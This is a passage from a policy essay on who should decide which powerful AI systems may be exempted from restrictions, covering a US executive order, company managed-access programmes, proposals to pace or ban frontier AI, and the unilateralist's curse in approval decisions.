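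The government's early access can delay access for the defenders who get the model next. An earlier version of the order allowed up to 90 days. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a developer would often have released a newer model before a 90-day review ended. The final order's 30 days are still more than half the median gap.

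Developers had a clear interest in the shorter period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, lists it as one of two notable changes from the May draft. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says the president reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. The shorter period may still have been sensible, since it also brings models to hospitals and utilities sooner.

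The choice of the NSA is harder to defend. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, but it also carries them out. In 2017 attackers disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, using a tool that the NSA had built and failed to keep secret. An agency that uses a borrowed model to find a software flaw may want to exploit the flaw before telling the people who could repair it. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model but leaves officials and developers to write them.

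A secret test is harder for developers to prepare for, but outsiders can't check it. The order doesn't require the government to publish its reasons, the number of trusted partners or the names of organisations it turned down.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI admit users

Companies have restricted their strongest models more than either government has. They limit release but not training, so the question of who should have a model comes up only after it has been built.

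Anthropic itself chose the first partners in Project Glasswing, including companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google and organisations that maintain widely used software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and asked them to share what they learned. OpenAI has several levels of access. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their staff. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to approved security partners. Even approved users may not steal data, make malware or test other people's systems without permission.

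OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, is the commercial product most similar to case A. R&D World reported that OpenAI restricted access to it in April because of biosecurity concerns. Applicants must show that their research is beneficial, that they supervise its safety and that they can control who uses the model. A regulator might set similar terms for a vaccine laboratory, but here OpenAI decides whether an applicant meets them.

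Honest users have little protection against either company's decisions. A hospital that Anthropic turns down has nowhere to appeal, and a laboratory that depends on GPT-Rosalind could lose it if OpenAI changed its terms. Neither company has to show that a weaker model would be inadequate, whereas users of ozone-depleting chemicals had to show that they had no alternative.

Managed access also benefits the developer. It brings in fees, gives the company detailed reports from expert users, and advertises the model as too powerful for ordinary customers. But a company loses sales by keeping its best model off the open market. The restrictions are some evidence that both companies take the danger seriously, but they don't show that either company has set the right limits.

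### Proposals to slow the frontier

In *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the open letter from AI employees, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four ways the United States could do what the letter's signatories wanted. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and call their ideas tentative. They recommend starting with the simplest option and moving towards the more demanding ones, but using either the second or the third, not both.

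The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. Existing models would stay in use, so defenders in case C would keep their model and might get more computing time on it. But a frontier company could not train a vaccine model on its own computers, because training doesn't serve customers directly. An independent biotechnology company might be unaffected.

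The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Because auditors might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. This rule would complicate cyber defence, because a team that used the safety share to search for software flaws would need an exception to avoid revealing them before anyone had repaired them.

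The third option restricts which models may automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This suits case C better than the others, because defenders could use a new model immediately while its developer waited nine months before using it to build a successor. However, auditors would have to tell the two uses apart, and a request to improve code may look the same in both.

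In the long run, they prefer a ceiling on the risk a company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. They give the example of an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just below that level for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than Ord's estimate of the risk from AI for the whole century. A regulator could choose a much lower figure.

A ceiling on risk would allow harmless systems without a list of exemptions. Case B, for example, would use almost none of its developer's allowance. But only the risk a company creates counts toward the ceiling, so the developer of case A would get no credit for making pandemics less likely unless assessors subtracted that benefit. Lifland and colleagues also warn that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

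The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less sure that pacing would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose five criteria for any intervention:

- It should cover only the development of AI that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should be cheap, or clearly useful, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
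- It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Case B would satisfy the first criterion without an exemption, and so would case A unless it could help someone cause a pandemic. Managed access to case C meets the second criterion but is in some tension with the last, because it lets a few companies decide which hospitals and banks get the best defences.

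Fist and colleagues would set a threshold for severe risk from automated AI research. If companies crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also recommend speeding up defensive uses of AI and technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. The government would thus go beyond permitting protective systems and help create them.

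Amodei's September essay makes no exception for defenders, who would wait for each stronger model along with everyone else. The outside evaluators he proposes would be the main safeguard. The limits he added in November on the speed of self-improvement would let a company finish a defensive model as long as AI did not speed up the work too much.

### Proposals to prohibit the most capable systems

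The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would prohibit only superintelligence, and it opens by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Cases A and B fall well outside this prohibition, as do the frontier models that defenders use now. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or whether a particular training run was heading for superintelligence.

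The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that sets much lower limits. It would ban training that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and supervise training above 10^22. Owners would have to keep clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips where inspectors could monitor them. The agreement's technical body could authorise exceptions for safe fields, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

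At these levels, some biological models would need an exception. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took roughly 4,700 hours on an H100. At 40% of the chip's top speed, that is about 7 × 10^21 operations, just below the level for supervision. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The usual rule of thumb, six times the product of these two numbers, gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the ceiling. A vaccine developer who wanted a model of that size would depend on the medical exception, and therefore on a body whose main task was to prevent superintelligence.

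Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a mixture of bans and incentives in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and limit how fast a system may run. Below the caps, developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. A safe harbour would exempt developers from strict liability if their systems were demonstrably weak, narrow or passive.

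Nobody would have to apply for Aguirre's safe harbour in advance, and it would give companies a financial reason to build cases A and B instead of a general agent. But it has the same weakness as other rules based on domain. A vaccine model that could also design a pathogen would be narrow and passive, so it would qualify unless the safe harbour added a condition on access.

### Who should decide?

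The rules and proposals give this power to very different people.

| Rule or proposal | Who lets a protective system through | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | A national authority, or the Commission if someone objects | The system must already meet the requirements |
| AI Act, national security | Each government | None in the AI Act itself |
| June 2026 order | The developer and the US government together | Rules on secrecy, security and use |
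| Managed access | The developer | Monitoring, and the power to end access |
| AI Futures Project, fourth option | Independent risk assessors | A ceiling on each company's risk |
| MIRI's draft agreement | An international technical body | Inspection of chips |
| Aguirre's safe harbour | Courts, after any harm | Liability for developers whose systems don't qualify |

A developer is a poor judge of whether its own system should be exempt. It knows the system best, but it keeps most of the profit if the system works and suffers only a small part of the harm if the system causes a catastrophe. A company facing a pause would also have a reason to call its next model defensive, since an exemption would let it keep training while its rivals stopped.

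Independent assessors can have the same problem if the developer picks and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. A government could avoid this by assigning the assessors and paying them from a common levy.

Assessors also need to see how a company uses an exempt model internally, because the company might use a defensive model to build its next general model. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would make developers report to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. It would also require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would make it harder for a company to hide abuse of an exemption, though it wouldn't prevent the abuse.

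If one company gets an exemption to train a stronger model for defenders, its competitors will ask for the same treatment. Refusing them would reward whoever applied first, and a cautious company that never applied would fall behind, contrary to the fourth of Fist and colleagues' criteria. Countries would face the same problem. China could describe a training run as defensive as easily as the United States could, and neither could verify the other's claim from outside.

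Lifland and colleagues think that a pause in the United States would also slow AI development in China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Exempting a frontier model would partly undo this effect. Managed access would make it harder for a rival to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, but spies could still steal the model itself.

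Another danger arises when several people can each grant an exemption, even if all of them are honest. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the news soon spreads.

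The decision goes wrong because the person who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to be too favourable. Suppose that a system is harmful on balance, and that each of n assessors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it safe. If they make their errors independently and any one of them can approve the system, the chance of a wrong approval is:

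1 − (1 − p)^n

If each assessor independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 10% with one assessor, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Adding assessors, even careful ones, makes the outcome worse because each one might make a mistake.

The simplest remedy is to require more assessors to agree, but wrongly refusing a protective system can also do harm. The next table assumes five assessors who are each wrong 10% of the time, whether the right decision is to approve or to refuse.

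| Rule for approval | Chance of approving a harmful system | Chance of refusing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one assessor is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the curse by letting the most pessimistic assessor decide for everyone. That may be right for training a new frontier model, where a wrong approval could be irreversible. In case B, it would block a useful system about two times in five to prevent a fairly small danger. Requiring only a majority makes both wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks rare.

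Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that someone who could act alone should do what the group would choose, for example by deferring to the majority. This is difficult when the group members are rival companies that don't share what they know. A user OpenAI turns down can try Anthropic or a smaller developer, so the least cautious company in effect sets the standard for access. For companies that take part, the June order reduces this risk by requiring them to choose partners together with the government.

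Under Article 46, the first decision has the same weakness because a single country makes it. If 27 national authorities each had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a system and a company applied to all of them, the chance of at least one approval would be about 42%. Other countries can object to an approval, which makes the decision collective. But countries that don't object within 15 days are treated as consenting, so this works only if they have the staff to examine a complicated system in that time.

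Voting also helps much less if the assessors make the same mistake. If five assessors all rely on the developer's own test of whether a vaccine model can design pathogens, and that test is wrong, all five will probably be wrong. A second test by people who didn't help build the model would do more to prevent a bad exemption than several extra votes based on the first test.
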